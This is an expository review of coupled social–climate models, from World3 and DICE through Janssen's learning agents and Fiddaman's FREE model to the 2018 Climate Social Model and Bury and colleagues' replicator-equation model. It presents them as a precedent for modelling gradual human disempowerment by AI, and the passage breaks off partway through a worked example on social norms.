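# Coupled Social–Climate Models as a Precedent for Modelling AI-Driven Disempowerment

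## From fixed emissions scenarios to responsive behaviour: background up to 2017

A coupled social–climate model is a computer model that simulates climate change and human behaviour together. Warming changes what people think and do, their actions change emissions, and emissions change warming. Researchers build these models to find out whether leaving out this feedback loop makes climate projections wrong, and if so by how much. Most projections leave it out because climate scientists usually start from a list of future emissions drawn up by others, which stays the same however hot the simulated world becomes.

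The omission could matter a good deal. In *How to model society's response to climate change*, the economist Frances Moore (2022) points out that projected warming in 2100 varies more across emissions pathways than it does from natural variability or uncertainty about the climate system. Most coupled models date from 2018 or later, but the ideas behind them, and some of the arguments against them, go back to the early 1970s.

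### Terms

A macro model describes a large system, such as the climate or a national economy, by a few aggregate quantities. The simplest climate models track little more than the carbon in the air and the average temperatures of the atmosphere and the ocean. These are state variables, which the model carries forward in time, so next year's temperature depends on this year's. An opinion module is the part of a model that describes how attitudes, norms or behaviour change in a population. Its state variable might be the share of adults who support a carbon tax.

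A quantity is exogenous if the modeller sets it from outside, and endogenous if the model's own equations produce it. World population is exogenous in most models that join the economy to the climate. The modeller enters a demographic forecast, and a famine inside the model cannot change it. Temperature is endogenous in the same models. Fiddaman observed in *A Feedback-Rich Climate-Economy Model*, a 1998 conference paper, that an exogenous input cuts any feedback loop that would otherwise run through it.

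Models can be coupled one way or both ways. If a researcher only feeds simulated temperatures into a model of crop yields, the coupling is one-way. If poor harvests then lead farmers to clear more forest, and the extra carbon goes back into the climate model, the coupling is two-way and there is a feedback. A reinforcing feedback strengthens the change that started it, as when melting sea ice exposes dark water that absorbs more sunlight. A dampening feedback weakens the change that started it, as would happen if hot summers led voters to support emissions cuts.

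People's responses to warming can raise or lower the final temperature, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that emissions would warm the world by 4 °C if nobody responded, and that each degree of warming leads people to cut emissions enough to avoid a quarter of a degree. Final warming W then satisfies W = 4 − 0.25W, which gives 3.2 °C, so a projection that ignores this response is 0.8 °C too high. Suppose instead that people respond to heat mainly by running air conditioners on coal power, and that each degree of warming adds a twentieth of a degree. Then W = 4 + 0.05W, which gives about 4.2 °C. This calculation leaves out timing, which causes much of the difficulty. A large part of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries, so cuts made in 2080 do little about carbon dioxide emitted in 2030.

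People who study the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society face the same modelling choice. An economist who projects how fast firms will replace workers with AI can treat public attitudes to the technology as a fixed assumption or let the model calculate them. If the spread of AI changes how willing people are to rely on it or vote for limits on it, and those attitudes affect how fast it spreads, a fixed assumption leaves out this feedback. The choice matters especially for gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that AI erodes human influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without a sudden takeover, because that hypothesis is largely about how these three affect one another.

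### World3 and the argument over data

World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, was the first global model of this general kind to reach a wide public. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens published the book in 1972. Nordhaus (1992) attributed its eager audience to worries about population growth and pollution and, after 1973, to soaring oil prices. World3 used system dynamics, a method that represents the world as stocks, flows and feedback loops. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the method. American Scientist (2012) describes him as the principal architect of the modelling scheme, although he was not one of the book's authors.

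World3 coupled population, industry, farming, pollution and non-renewable resources. Industrial output raised living standards and, in a reinforcing loop, built more factories. Factories used up resources, and as the best deposits ran out, industry had to spend more of its capital on extraction and had less to reinvest. In the standard run, growth continued into the twenty-first century, overshot what the resources could support, and turned into a decline of both industry and population. Some human behaviour was endogenous, since family size responded to income, but the model did not include people foreseeing the decline and changing policy to avoid it. Testing a policy change meant altering the model's settings and running it again.

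The Yale economist William Nordhaus published the best-known attack, "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data", in 1973. It was formally aimed at Forrester's 1971 book *World Dynamics*, which described World3's smaller predecessor. The chemist Ugo Bardi, who sides with *The Limits to Growth*, reads it as an attack on that book as well. Nordhaus objected that the curves linking one quantity to another came from the modeller's judgement, whereas an economist would have estimated them from observations. He was blunter in an interview with the Dutch journalist Willem Oltmans, whom he asked to imagine researchers announcing that a computer has shown cancer and heart disease disappearing within fifty years, then admitting when pressed that they have no data and simply thought about the problem. In the same interview, reprinted in Spanish in *Debate sobre el crecimiento* (Oltmans, 1975), he also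 gave the MIT team credit for trying to make its assumptions explicit.

Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus was wrong to test the model's relationships by comparing single curves, such as the one relating births to living standards, with historical data. Each curve described the effect of one variable with everything else held constant, but in the historical data food supply, crowding and pollution had changed too. They argued that only the output of the whole model could fairly be compared with such data.

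The reply has some merit, and anyone who builds an opinion module will face the same problem, because a survey shows the joint result of many influences, which no single equation in the module has to reproduce. But the reply doesn't supply the missing measurements. An unmeasured curve could be steeper or flatter than the modeller drew it, and in a model with many feedback loops a modest error can grow over a century. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a RAND Corporation critique, concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how suitable their model was.

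A further criticism concerned behaviour more than data. Marco Janssen's *An Evolutionary Integrated Modeling Approach* (1999) gave two possible reasons why the 1972 scenarios had not come true: people had adapted, and the scenarios had been too pessimistic about human ingenuity and about what nature could bear. It was early to judge the scenarios, since the standard run put the decline in the following century. But the first reason identifies a structural problem. Energy users had responded to the oil crises by becoming more efficient, and a model that holds policy fixed cannot represent such responses.

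### Optimising planners and fixed scenarios

In 1992 Nordhaus published DICE, a model that most later work on climate economics copied or disputed. It is an integrated assessment model (IAM), which combines economy, energy and climate to study climate policy. Fiddaman (1995), in *Formulation Experiments with a Simple Climate/ Economy Model*, describes it as a conventional economic growth model with simple carbon and temperature components added. Capital and labour produce output, which produces emissions. Emissions raise the temperature, and warming destroys part of the output. The coupling is two-way, and the feedback is dampening because a damaged economy emits less.

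DICE represents human decision-making through a single imaginary planner, who chooses investment and emissions cuts for every period at once. The planner's aim is to maximise total welfare over the whole run, with the welfare of later generations counting for less. Other IAMs contain far more detail about power stations and fuels, and many of them search for the cheapest way to meet a given temperature target. Both approaches reduce human behaviour to a calculation of the best available course. Mathias, Debeljak and colleagues, in *Grounding Social Foundations for Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change* (2020), describe the typical IAM as a world of one or a few rational, farsighted agents with correct beliefs about the future. Such agents have nothing to learn, and they do not panic after a flood, lose interest after a mild winter or vote out a government over fuel prices.

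Optimisation has a legitimate use as a benchmark that estimates what an efficient policy would cost and achieve. Mathias and colleagues accept this use even though they want to rebuild the models. The benchmark becomes misleading when readers treat it as a forecast. Later critics went further and objected to IAMs altogether.

Climate scientists needed emissions figures for models that contain no economy, and they took them from published scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, issued one set in 2000 in its Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES). The four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) followed about a decade later, each named after the extra heating it reaches in 2100, from 2.6 to 8.5 watts per square metre. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) then added five storylines about population,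 education, growth and technology. In all three sets, human behaviour is fixed before the climate model starts. The society in RCP8.5 keeps burning large amounts of coal to the end of the century, however much the climate has changed by 2050. The baseline SSPs leave out both new climate policy and the effects of climate change.

Modellers used fixed scenarios so that they could compare the physics in their models. When dozens of research groups run their models on identical emissions, any difference in the results must come from the physics. However, as Moore notes, nobody can attach probabilities to the pathways, so an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall has a list of possible futures but no guidance on which to expect.

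### Agents who change their minds

Janssen, who worked at the Dutch National Institute of Public Health and the Environment, complained in his working paper *The Battle of Perspectives* (Janssen, 1995) that neither of the usual methods, scenarios and optimisation, could deal with surprise. A scenario loses its meaning if people learn and react along the way, and an optimising planner with perfect knowledge has nothing to react to. He and Bert de Vries published a journal article with the same title in 1998. In their model, agents hold different views of how the world works and how to manage it, and the share with each view changes as observations come in.

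The views come from Cultural Theory, a scheme that the anthropologist Michael Thompson and two co-authors set out in 1990. They held that people keep a worldview until repeated surprises lead them to abandon it. Janssen used three of the scheme's five types and represented each numerically as a belief about the climate and the economy, together with a rule for policy.

| | Individualist | Hierarchist | Egalitarian |
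|---|---|---|---|
| Nature is | stable and abundant | stable within limits | fragile |
| Warming from a doubling of CO₂ | 0.5 °C | 2.5 °C | 5.5 °C |
| Economic loss at 3 °C | none | 1.3% | 32% |
| Years to halve the fossil share of energy | 1,000, shortened towards 20 once damage is large (for example 1% of output) | 100, shortened in steps as warming passes 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 °C | 20 from the start |

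Each of the 50 agents is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three types, and few sit exactly at a corner. An agent might be 60% hierarchist, 30% individualist and 10% egalitarian, for example. World policy in a given year is the average of the three types' preferred policies, weighted by each type's support.

The agents then learn from the thermometer. Every year, each worldview implies an expected warming E, which follows from the measured concentration of carbon dioxide C, its starting value C₀, and the climate sensitivity S that the worldview takes for granted (the warming from a doubling of CO₂, in the second row of the table):

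E(this year) = 0.95 × E(last year) + 0.05 × S × log₂(C / C₀)

The factor 0.05 represents the oceans' delaying effect on warming. If the concentration settled at one and a half times its starting value, the individualist would eventually expect 0.3 °C of warming, the hierarchist 1.5 °C and the egalitarian 3.2 °C. The model compares these expectations with the simulated temperature. An agent has no reason to change if its error stays within a tolerance, which is 0.5 °C in the main experiments. Beyond that, the "fitness" of its worldview falls as the error grows. A genetic algorithm, a procedure that imitates natural selection, then copies the fitter worldviews more often, mixes parts of them and adds occasional random changes. The new mix of agents sets the next year's policy, which determines emissions and so affects the simulated temperature.

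Janssen ran this population in three worlds, each matching the beliefs of one type of agent. In the 1999 paper's averages over 100 runs, emissions in the fragile world level off and then fall to less than half their starting amount, though the temperature still rises by about 2.5 °C. In the hierarchist's world, emissions settle about 50% above the starting amount and warming reaches 1.5 °C. In the stable world, emissions keep climbing and little warming follows. Emissions are therefore lowest in the world that warms most. Combining fixed scenarios with a range of climate sensitivities does not produce this pattern, because the highest emissions can be paired with the most sensitive climate and nobody reacts.

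Janssen acknowledged that agents built to adapt will unsurprisingly do so. The results about timing are more informative because the assumptions do not settle them in advance. In the 1995 runs, if individualists dominated at the start, learning was too slow to save the fragile world's economy. They kept investing for growth and did not replace fossil fuels, and the damage was under way by the time the temperature had discredited their view.

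In one experiment he also misled the agents by adding an unrelated cooling effect that hides part of the warming until about 2050 and then disappears. Sulphur pollution had been masking some of the real warming in a similar way. In a fragile world that starts with egalitarians in charge, the mild temperatures discredit them, other views gain ground, and emissions cuts slow down. The world ends up about 1 °C warmer in 2100 than it would have been without the cooling effect. In 1999 Janssen attributed this to cuts that start later and also proceed more slowly, because the individualist style of management has become entrenched. When he raised the tolerance to 1 °C, agents who began as individualists in the fragile world stayed individualists even after the cooling effect had disappeared.

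Nordhaus's old objection largely applies here too. The half-degree tolerance is not based on a survey, and Janssen called the choice of 50 agents rather arbitrary. The agents judge their worldviews by temperature alone, although real egalitarians and individualists presumably care about different evidence. Janssen also made sure that one of the three extreme views was always exactly right, so the population always has a correct view to find. He offered the model as an illustration and did not claim it was realistic. A narrower limit, which matters for later work, is that the agents represent international decision-makers. The model has no public, no one hears arguments from neighbours, and policy follows the average view without elections or lobbying.

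### Behaviour without opinions

Fiddaman approached the problem from system dynamics, the tradition that had produced World3, and focused on how firms and investors behave. His model, FREE (Feedback-Rich Energy-Economy), drops the assumption that everyone chooses optimally. Investors extrapolate from current energy prices, notice changes late, and respond after a further delay. A factory built for cheap energy continues to need a lot of energy until the factory wears out. The cost of each energy source falls by 20% with every doubling of experience in producing it, so whichever source is already ahead tends to stay ahead.

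One experiment in Fiddaman's 1998 paper shows why it can matter whether a quantity is endogenous. Fiddaman first ran the model with no carbon tax and recorded how energy technology improved. He then built a second version that took this recorded path as an exogenous input, as most IAMs do. Without a tax, the two versions give identical results, so comparing them with historical data could not distinguish them. With a tax, the version with learning shifts investment to renewables, which makes them cheaper and attracts more investment, whereas technology in the other version follows the same path as before.

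With learning, the best constant tax was $170 per ton of carbon, which cut emissions in 2100 by 79%. Without learning, it was $118, which cut them by 67%. A model that holds an input fixed can therefore fit the past perfectly and still mislead about the effect of a policy, and the same would be true if the fixed input were public opinion.

Other assumptions changed the result even more. With settings close to those of DICE, the best tax in FREE was $15 per ton, compared with $950 in Fiddaman's standard run. Much of that gap comes from assumptions that are not about behaviour in the ordinary sense. The $950 figure depends on oil and gas owners charging too little for a resource that is running out, and when Fiddaman added a separate tax to correct for this, the best carbon tax fell to $170. Discounting the welfare of future generations in the usual way, which is an ethical choice, lowered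 it from $170 to $38. Among the behavioural changes, letting the economy adjust quickly lowered the tax from $170 to $98, while assuming that buyers underestimate energy prices by a fifth raised it to $260. Fiddaman warned that the assumptions interact, so these separate effects cannot be added up to settle who was right.

Fiddaman (2002), in *Exploring policy options with a behavioral climate–economy model*, used the FREE model to compare taxes with emissions permits of the kind that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol had introduced. Nearly all the policies were a net benefit, and taxes did better than fixed permits in almost all circumstances. But the modeller still chose the policies. FREE can include a tax that rises with the concentration of carbon dioxide, which is a kind of feedback, but the model does not represent whether voters would accept a tax of $170 a ton. Population was also exogenous,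 and Fiddaman thought that even a crude attempt to make it endogenous would yield insights that the standard forecasts could not.

Few others followed either route. *An Integrated System Dynamics Model for Analyzing Behaviour of the Social-Economic-Climatic System* (Davies and Simonovic, 2008) joined eight sectors, including population, land use and water, but had no sector for opinion. *The impact of personal beliefs on climate change* (Geisendorf, 2016) updated Janssen's model about twenty years after the original, and *Evolutionary Climate-Change Modelling* (Geisendorf, 2018) still called agent-based climate–economy models an exception. By 2017, modellers had simulated decision-makers who learn from the global temperature and investors who respond late to prices. They had paid much less attention to ordinary people who live through a heatwave, worry about it for a while and forget, and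 the coupled model of 2018 started with these people.

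## 2018: extreme weather, risk perception and emissions in one model

Beckage, Gross and colleagues presented the Climate Social Model in *Linking models of human behaviour and climate alters projected climate change* (*Nature Climate Change*, January 2018). In it, extreme weather alarms people, who may then change their emissions, which alters the chance of more extreme weather. Depending on the assumptions about behaviour, the model projected 3.4 to 6.2 °C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.9 °C when the climate part ran alone.

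The climate part is C-ROADS (Climate Rapid Overview and Decision Support), a simple model that calculates a single average temperature for the whole planet. Climate Interactive, which developed it, uses system dynamics, the method used to build World3.

The social part of the model comes from the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. In this theory, people's intentions predict what they do. Those intentions depend on their attitude (how good or bad they think the behaviour is), the perceived social norm (how common or widely approved they think it is) and perceived behavioural control (how easy they think it would be). A homeowner is likely to buy solar panels if she thinks they are worthwhile, sees them on her neighbours' roofs and believes she can afford them.

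### From temperature to emissions and back

At the start of each simulated year, the temperature from C-ROADS sets the expected number of extreme temperature events. This number rises linearly with global temperature relative to 2010, a relationship Beckage and colleagues took from observations. The actual number is drawn at random from a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of independent events from their average rate. If the expected number is 4, about one year in eleven has no more than one event, and about one in twenty has eight or more. People in the model can therefore have several quiet years in a row while the planet warms.

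It is uncertain how quickly extreme events increase with warming. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) presents a later model of the same kind, with a base rate of four events that rises by 10% for each degree of warming. The 10% is a figure for heavy rain, which the model applies to all extreme weather. At that rate, 3 °C of warming adds just over one event, while chance alone often moves the count by two.

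The next step is what Beckage and colleagues call sensing and forgetting. Society has one collective memory of extreme events, M. If N is the number of events this year, A is the average number over a preceding period, and F is the "time to forget" in years, the memory changes as follows:

M(this year) = (1 − 1/F) × M(last year) + N − A

Subtracting A represents habituation, in which people notice only what exceeds their recent experience. If F is 10, a tenth of the memory fades every year, and an event loses half its weight in about seven years. There is some evidence for such fading. For example, house prices in flooded areas drop after a flood, but the discount shrinks over time.

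Together, the two rules make people respond to worsening weather rather than to bad weather as such. Suppose the yearly number of events rises by one per decade and people compare each year with the previous ten. Each year then has, on average, 0.55 more events than the ten-year average, and with F at 10 the memory settles at 5.5. If the number of events stops rising, even at a very high level, the ten-year average catches up, and the memory fades along with people's concern.

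People's memory of events determines how much risk they perceive, following one of three curves described below. Their attitude combines perceived risk with perceived efficacy, the belief that their own choices affect emissions. The model combines attitude with the social norm and then limits the result by perceived control.

The modeller sets norm and control as numbers between 0 and 1. A norm close to 1 means that people see cutting emissions as normal and approved, and a norm close to 0 means that they see high emissions that way. The norm stays fixed even if the population's views change. Bury, Bauch and Anand (2019) objected to this in *Charting pathways to climate change mitigation in a coupled socio-climate model* when they built an alternative.

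Finally, behaviour changes emissions. Emissions cannot rise or fall by more than 5% from one year to the next, and they cannot drop below 20 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, Gt) of carbon dioxide a year, a minimum that represents the emissions present-day society cannot do without. C-ROADS then calculates a new temperature from the new emissions, and the cycle repeats for the next year.

### Reversible and cumulative action

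Beckage and colleagues ran the model with two kinds of response. A non-cumulative response is easy to reverse, and the model calculates it afresh each year, while a cumulative response lasts, and the model adds each year's change to those already made. *Curbing Climate Change* (2018), a press release from NIMBioS, one of the project's two host institutes, gave home insulation and hybrid cars as examples of lasting changes, and adjusting the thermostat or driving less as short-term ones.

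The difference is large even when people are equally concerned in both cases. Suppose that the world emits 40 Gt a year, that people can change 20 Gt of this, and that their concern is enough to cut the changeable part by 2% a year for 30 years. Two per cent of 20 Gt is 0.4 Gt. If the action is reversible, emissions are 39.6 Gt every year, and the total saving is 30 × 0.4 = 12 Gt. If it accumulates, the saving is 0.4 Gt in the first year, 0.8 Gt in the second and 12 Gt in the thirtieth:

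0.4 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 0.4 × 465 = 186 Gt

Without any action, emissions over the 30 years would total 1,200 Gt. Reversible action avoids 1% of that and cumulative action 15.5%. If everyone loses interest in year 31, emissions return to 40 Gt a year in the reversible case but stay at 28 Gt a year in the cumulative case, so the gap grows by another 12 Gt every year.

In the simulations with reversible responses, warming in 2100 stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 °C whatever the other settings. Cumulative responses widened the range to between 3.4 and 6.2 °C, because lasting changes can lower emissions, as insulation does, or raise them, as a new motorway or coal plant does. This is one of the paper's more reliable results, since it depends more on arithmetic than on psychology. However, it assumes that lasting changes never wear off. Owners rarely remove insulation, but governments sometimes repeal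 carbon taxes, so real responses are probably somewhere between reversible and cumulative.

### Which assumptions moved the temperature

The full experiment consisted of 766,656 simulations, each with a different combination of settings. One setting was the functional form, the shape of the curve that links one quantity to another. Most applications of the theory of planned behaviour assume a straight line. Beckage and colleagues added logistic and cubic curves to cover the likely range of human reactions.

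| Functional form | Response to the first extra events | Response as events multiply | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | strong | little further change | 3.4–6.2 °C |
| Linear | moderate | moderate | 3.4–5.9 °C |
| Cubic | weak | strong | 3.6–5.2 °C |

A simplified example shows how much the curves can differ. Let memory and response both run from 0 to 1, and suppose memory is at 0.2. A straight line gives a response of 0.2. A cubic curve gives 0.2³ = 0.008, so hardly anyone reacts. A logistic curve that rises steeply near the low end could already give more than half of the maximum. The three responses are about the same when memory reaches 1, but by then decades have passed. Earlier emissions cuts keep more carbon dioxide out of the air over time, so the curve affects the final temperature even if everybody ends up equally alarmed.

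Beckage and colleagues attribute this effect in their abstract to the form of the "response to extreme events", but their experiment cannot separate that response from the other steps in the social part of the model. Within any one run, they used the same curve for every social step, including the one that brings in norms.

To find out which settings mattered most, they used a regression tree, which splits the runs into two groups at whichever setting best separates hot outcomes from cool ones, then splits each group again in the same way. The table follows the tree from all the runs down to the coolest and hottest groups. Each row adds a condition to those above it, and the percentages are shares of all the runs.

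| Towards the coolest group | Average warming | Towards the hottest group | Average warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs (100%) | 4.9 °C | All runs (100%) | 4.9 °C |
| Norm at least 0.55 (45%) | 4.7 °C | Norm below 0.55 (55%) | 5.0 °C |
| Cumulative response (23%) | 4.5 °C | Cumulative response (27%) | 5.1 °C |
| Logistic or linear curve (15%) | 4.3 °C | Norm below 0.35 (18%) | 5.2 °C |
| Control at least 0.45 (8%) | 4.0 °C | Logistic or linear curve (12%) | 5.3 °C |
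| Logistic curve (4%) | 3.8 °C | Control at least 0.45 (7%) | 5.5 °C |
| | | Logistic curve (3%) | 5.7 °C |

The model runs divide first by social norm, then by whether responses last, and then by functional form and perceived control. Perceived control amplifies the effect of the norm. If people feel unable to change anything, warming stays close to 4.9 °C even when the norm strongly favours emissions cuts. If they feel able to act, the outcome depends on the norm, and the coolest and hottest groups of runs both have fairly high control. A norm slightly below 0.5 still leads to some cooling, because the worsening weather improves attitudes enough to outweigh the norm.

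Perceived efficacy mattered much less, as did how people notice and forget extreme events, which is surprising in a model about reactions to the weather. Fast forgetting was associated with the very hottest runs but otherwise had little effect. In the hot runs, the weather presumably still pushes people towards supporting emissions cuts, but a norm in favour of high emissions outweighs this effect. The upper part of the temperature range therefore depends heavily on a parameter that the modeller set and that the simulated weather cannot change.

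The simulations show that human responses could avoid up to 1.5 °C of warming, and Louis Gross, the director of NIMBioS and a co-author, said in the press release that the key result was "some rational basis for hope". But the average warming over all the runs is 4.9 °C, the same as without the social part, and whether behaviour helps or harms depends on norms that the model takes as given.

### Is behaviour as uncertain as the climate?

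The paper's best-known claim is that uncertainty about behaviour is similar in size to uncertainty about the physics. When Beckage and colleagues varied the social settings, warming in 2100 ranged from 3.4 to 6.2 °C, a spread of 2.8 °C. When they left out the social part and varied the climate sensitivity (warming per doubling of carbon dioxide) between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, it ranged from 2.9 to 6.4 °C, a spread of 3.5 °C. They concluded that researchers should put similar effort into measuring both.

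However, the two ranges are not comparable. The limits of 1.5 and 4.5 °C are the IPCC's "likely" range, which means a probability of at least 66%, so up to a third of the probability may lie outside the physical range. The behavioural range runs from the coolest to the hottest of all the simulations, including cases where all of humanity holds an extreme norm until 2100. Nobody estimated how probable those cases are. Simulating only norms between 0.3 and 0.7 would probably have made behaviour look less uncertain without improving knowledge of real norms.

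The share of simulations with a given outcome doesn't show how probable that outcome is. About three quarters of the runs belong to final groups of the regression tree with average warming between 4.8 and 5.0 °C. This doesn't show that behaviour hardly matters, because the share depends on the mix of runs, and reversible responses make up half of them only because the design gave both kinds of response equal numbers. In *Incorporating human behaviour into Earth system modelling*, Beckage, Moore and Lacasse (2022) later acknowledged the general point that trying many parameter values shows what a model can do, but finding out what is probable takes better data.

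The assumed limits on emissions also affect the comparison. The coolest runs all reached the floor of 20 Gt a year. When Beckage and colleagues removed the floor, the minimum warming fell by 0.6 °C, to 2.8 °C. This would widen the behavioural range from 2.8 to 3.4 °C, making it almost as wide as the physical range. Under the 5% limit, emissions starting at 40 Gt would take at least 14 years to reach the floor. The floor also rules out net-zero emissions, however alarmed people become, and it stays at 20 Gt until 2100 even though it is based on society's current needs. Beckage and colleagues wrote that better evidence for both limits could improve the projections.

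The 4.9 °C starting point may also be too high. It is hotter than the roughly 4 °C that Bury and colleagues associate with the high-emissions pathway RCP8.5, and Beckage and colleagues, in their 2022 review, consider even that pathway's emissions well above what is likely. If emissions were lower to begin with, the weather would worsen more slowly and people would have less to cut, so their behaviour would probably change the temperature by fewer degrees.

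These objections don't undermine the finding that behaviour and physics interact. With some settings, a climate sensitivity of 6 °C had the same effect as one of 3.3 °C, because fast warming led people to cut emissions sooner. Janssen had found something similar in the 1990s, with emissions ending up lowest in the simulated world that warmed most. The 2022 review therefore argues that adding behaviour to climate models may narrow the range of their projections, because people cut emissions when warming is severe but are unwilling to pay for cuts when it is mild. However, the low-norm runs of 2018 suggest that this dampening feedback is not guaranteed.

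### One theory and one population

*Formalizing the Theory of Planned Behavior in Agent-Based Models, Literature review* (2024) describes the theory of planned behaviour as a statistical model that modellers have to put into dynamic form, which they do in various ways. Psychologists can use the theory to explain why some people recycle and others don't without specifying how fast an attitude changes after a flood. Beckage and colleagues had to add the moving average, the time to forget and the three curves themselves.

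In *One Theory*, Muelder and Filatova (2018) tested how much such decisions matter. They simulated 5,800 homeowners in the Dutch municipality of Dalfsen, who decide every six months for 15 years whether to install solar panels. They kept the household data the same but changed how the theory was coded. In one version, a household must pass a partly random affordability test before it compares having panels with not having them. In another, the affordability test compares income with the panels' payback time, and a household that passes buys panels if the benefits exceed a fixed threshold. A further version has no such test and adds affordability to the other advantages and drawbacks, so enthusiasm can make up for a low income. The simulated outcomes differed in both pattern and size.

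In their 2018 climate model, Beckage and colleagues made perceived control a constraint on action. If they had added it to attitude and norm instead, a strong norm could have led to emissions cuts even among people who felt little control, and the interaction between norm and control, one of their main findings, might have been much weaker.

The first link in the chain, from extreme weather to lower emissions, is also open to question. Anderson, Bart and colleagues (2018) warned in *The dangers of disaster-driven responses to climate change* that rare, severe events tend to trigger demands for immediate action, and that the resulting measures may be inefficient or even harmful in the long run. A town that has just flooded may spend its money on a higher embankment, which does not reduce emissions. The Climate Social Model leaves out this kind of response, because the people in it can only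 change how much they emit.

Beckage and colleagues recommended faster research into whether climate change contributed to a particular heatwave or storm, because it might make the public response more like the logistic curve. They did not test this in their simulations, and the logistic curve produced the hottest runs as well as the coolest. Survey evidence offers partial support. Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, studied 71,922 people in 68 countries and found that those who blame climate change for extreme weather are more likely to support climate policies. However, people who already worry about climate change may be more likely to blame it for a storm, so the correlation doesn't show that a scientific finding would change anyone's mind.

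In *The Earth has humans, so why don't our climate models?*, Beckage, Lacasse and colleagues (2020) pointed out that their model's results came from one version of one behavioural theory, joined to a climate model without geography. They had also treated everyone on Earth as one homogeneous group. In reality, the countries that emit most are often not the ones that suffer most, so the people with the strongest reason to react may have few emissions to cut. They proposed that several teams build social models from different theories and run them under common conditions, as climate scientists do with climate models. They expected the social models to disagree with one another more than climate models do.

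## 2019 to 2021: attitudes that spread from person to person

In the 2018 model, people react to the weather but not to one another, and the modeller fixes the social norm. Bury and colleagues objected to both features. In real life, when a family installs solar panels, its neighbours can see what they cost and how well they work, and once most roofs on the street have them, a bare roof begins to look odd. In their model, published in *PLOS Computational Biology* in 2019, people copy one another and the norm is whatever most people currently do.

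Modelling attitudes as spreading from person to person mainly affects when behaviour changes. If people respond directly to the weather, their efforts should roughly keep pace with climate change. Behaviour they learn from one another can instead stay almost the same for decades while the planet warms, and then change quickly.

### Copying whoever seems better off

Everyone in the model is either a mitigator, who cuts emissions, or a non-mitigator. The state variable x is the share of mitigators. Mitigators pay a cost α, such as the price of solar panels, and non-mitigators pay a cost γ, such as a carbon tax. Concern about warming makes mitigation more attractive and inaction less so. Each behaviour also becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, which adds δx to the payoff of mitigators and δ(1 − x) to that of non-mitigators. Subtracting one payoff from the other gives the advantage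 of mitigating:

−β + f(T) + δ(2x − 1)

Here β is the net cost of mitigating (α − γ), f(T) is the perceived cost of warming, and δ is the strength of social norms. The last term is negative when mitigators are a minority, zero when they are half the population, and positive when they are a majority.

People compare themselves with others at the social learning rate κ. Each non-mitigator meets mitigators at the rate κx, and non-mitigators make up 1 − x of the population, so these meetings happen at the rate κx(1 − x). If mitigators have the higher payoff, the non-mitigator switches with a probability proportional to the difference. If non-mitigators have the higher payoff, mitigators switch in the other direction by the same rule. The yearly change in the share of mitigators is therefore:

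dx/dt = κx(1 − x)[−β + f(T) + δ(2x − 1)]

This is a replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when few people mitigate, because there are few mitigators to copy, and when almost everyone does, because few people are left to persuade. If x is exactly zero, it stays at zero, because people in the model only adopt behaviour they have seen in someone else.

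The term f(T) measures motivation to mitigate, not material damage, and has no natural unit. A flood damages the homes of mitigators and non-mitigators alike, and one household's solar panels do not noticeably cool the planet, so material damage gives nobody a selfish reason to start mitigating. Wisniewski, Zdyrski and Fu (2026) use a similar term in *Homophily and wealth inequality shape mitigation behavior in coupled social-climate models* and interpret it as the psychological burden of doing nothing and the side benefits of acting, such as better health.

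Bury and colleagues gave f an S-shaped curve, so perceived cost is low at first, rises steeply around a critical temperature and then levels off at a maximum. They chose this shape partly because the world had responded slowly to the warming of the previous decade.

People in the model respond to a forecast of the temperature, which they make by extending the recent trend:

forecast = T(now) + (years ahead ÷ years back) × [T(now) − T(years back)]

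In the baseline, people project future warming from the trend over the past ten years. If warming is 1.2 °C now and was 1.0 °C ten years ago, people who look 25 years ahead expect 1.2 + 2.5 × 0.2 = 1.7 °C.

Finally, emissions equal a baseline amount multiplied by 1 − x. Mitigators emit nothing, so emissions fall to zero if everyone mitigates, which the 2018 model did not allow. The baseline keeps growing after 2014 but gradually levels off, as population and energy demand are expected to. A simple model of the carbon cycle and the planet's heat balance turns emissions into temperature, and the new temperature changes people's forecasts.

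### How much concern it takes to start a change

For a given level of perceived cost f, the share of mitigators stops changing at 0, at 1 and wherever the square bracket equals zero. Solving for that third point gives:

x* = 1/2 + (β − f) / (2δ)

When x* lies between 0 and 1, it is an unstable equilibrium and therefore a tipping point. If the share of mitigators is slightly above x*, mitigating has the higher payoff, so more people mitigate, which strengthens the norm in favour of mitigating. If the share is slightly below x*, the same process runs in reverse. Warming raises f, which lowers x*, and mitigation starts to spread once x* drops below the actual share of mitigators.

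The same condition can be written as f > β + δ(1 − 2x), and the table uses β = 1. The population starts with 5% mitigators in the middle column and 95% in the right-hand column.

| Strength of norms (δ) | Mitigation spreads from 5% if f is above | Mitigation declines from 95% if f is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 2.35 | never |

These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Bury and colleagues varied δ between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first row lies outside their range and shows the effect of very weak norms.

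Strong norms therefore raise the amount of concern needed to start a change. If f has a maximum of 5 and the steepness that Wisniewski and colleagues use, raising f from 1.18 to 1.90 takes about 0.23 °C of extra warming. At 0.2 °C per decade, this could delay the change by roughly 11 years.

The full delay is longer because the share of mitigators shrinks until the climate makes mitigation attractive, which leaves fewer of them for others to copy. With κ = 0.05 and f = 0.5, well below the threshold, the share falls from 5% to about 3.6% after ten years if δ is 0.2, and to about 2.5% if δ is 1.

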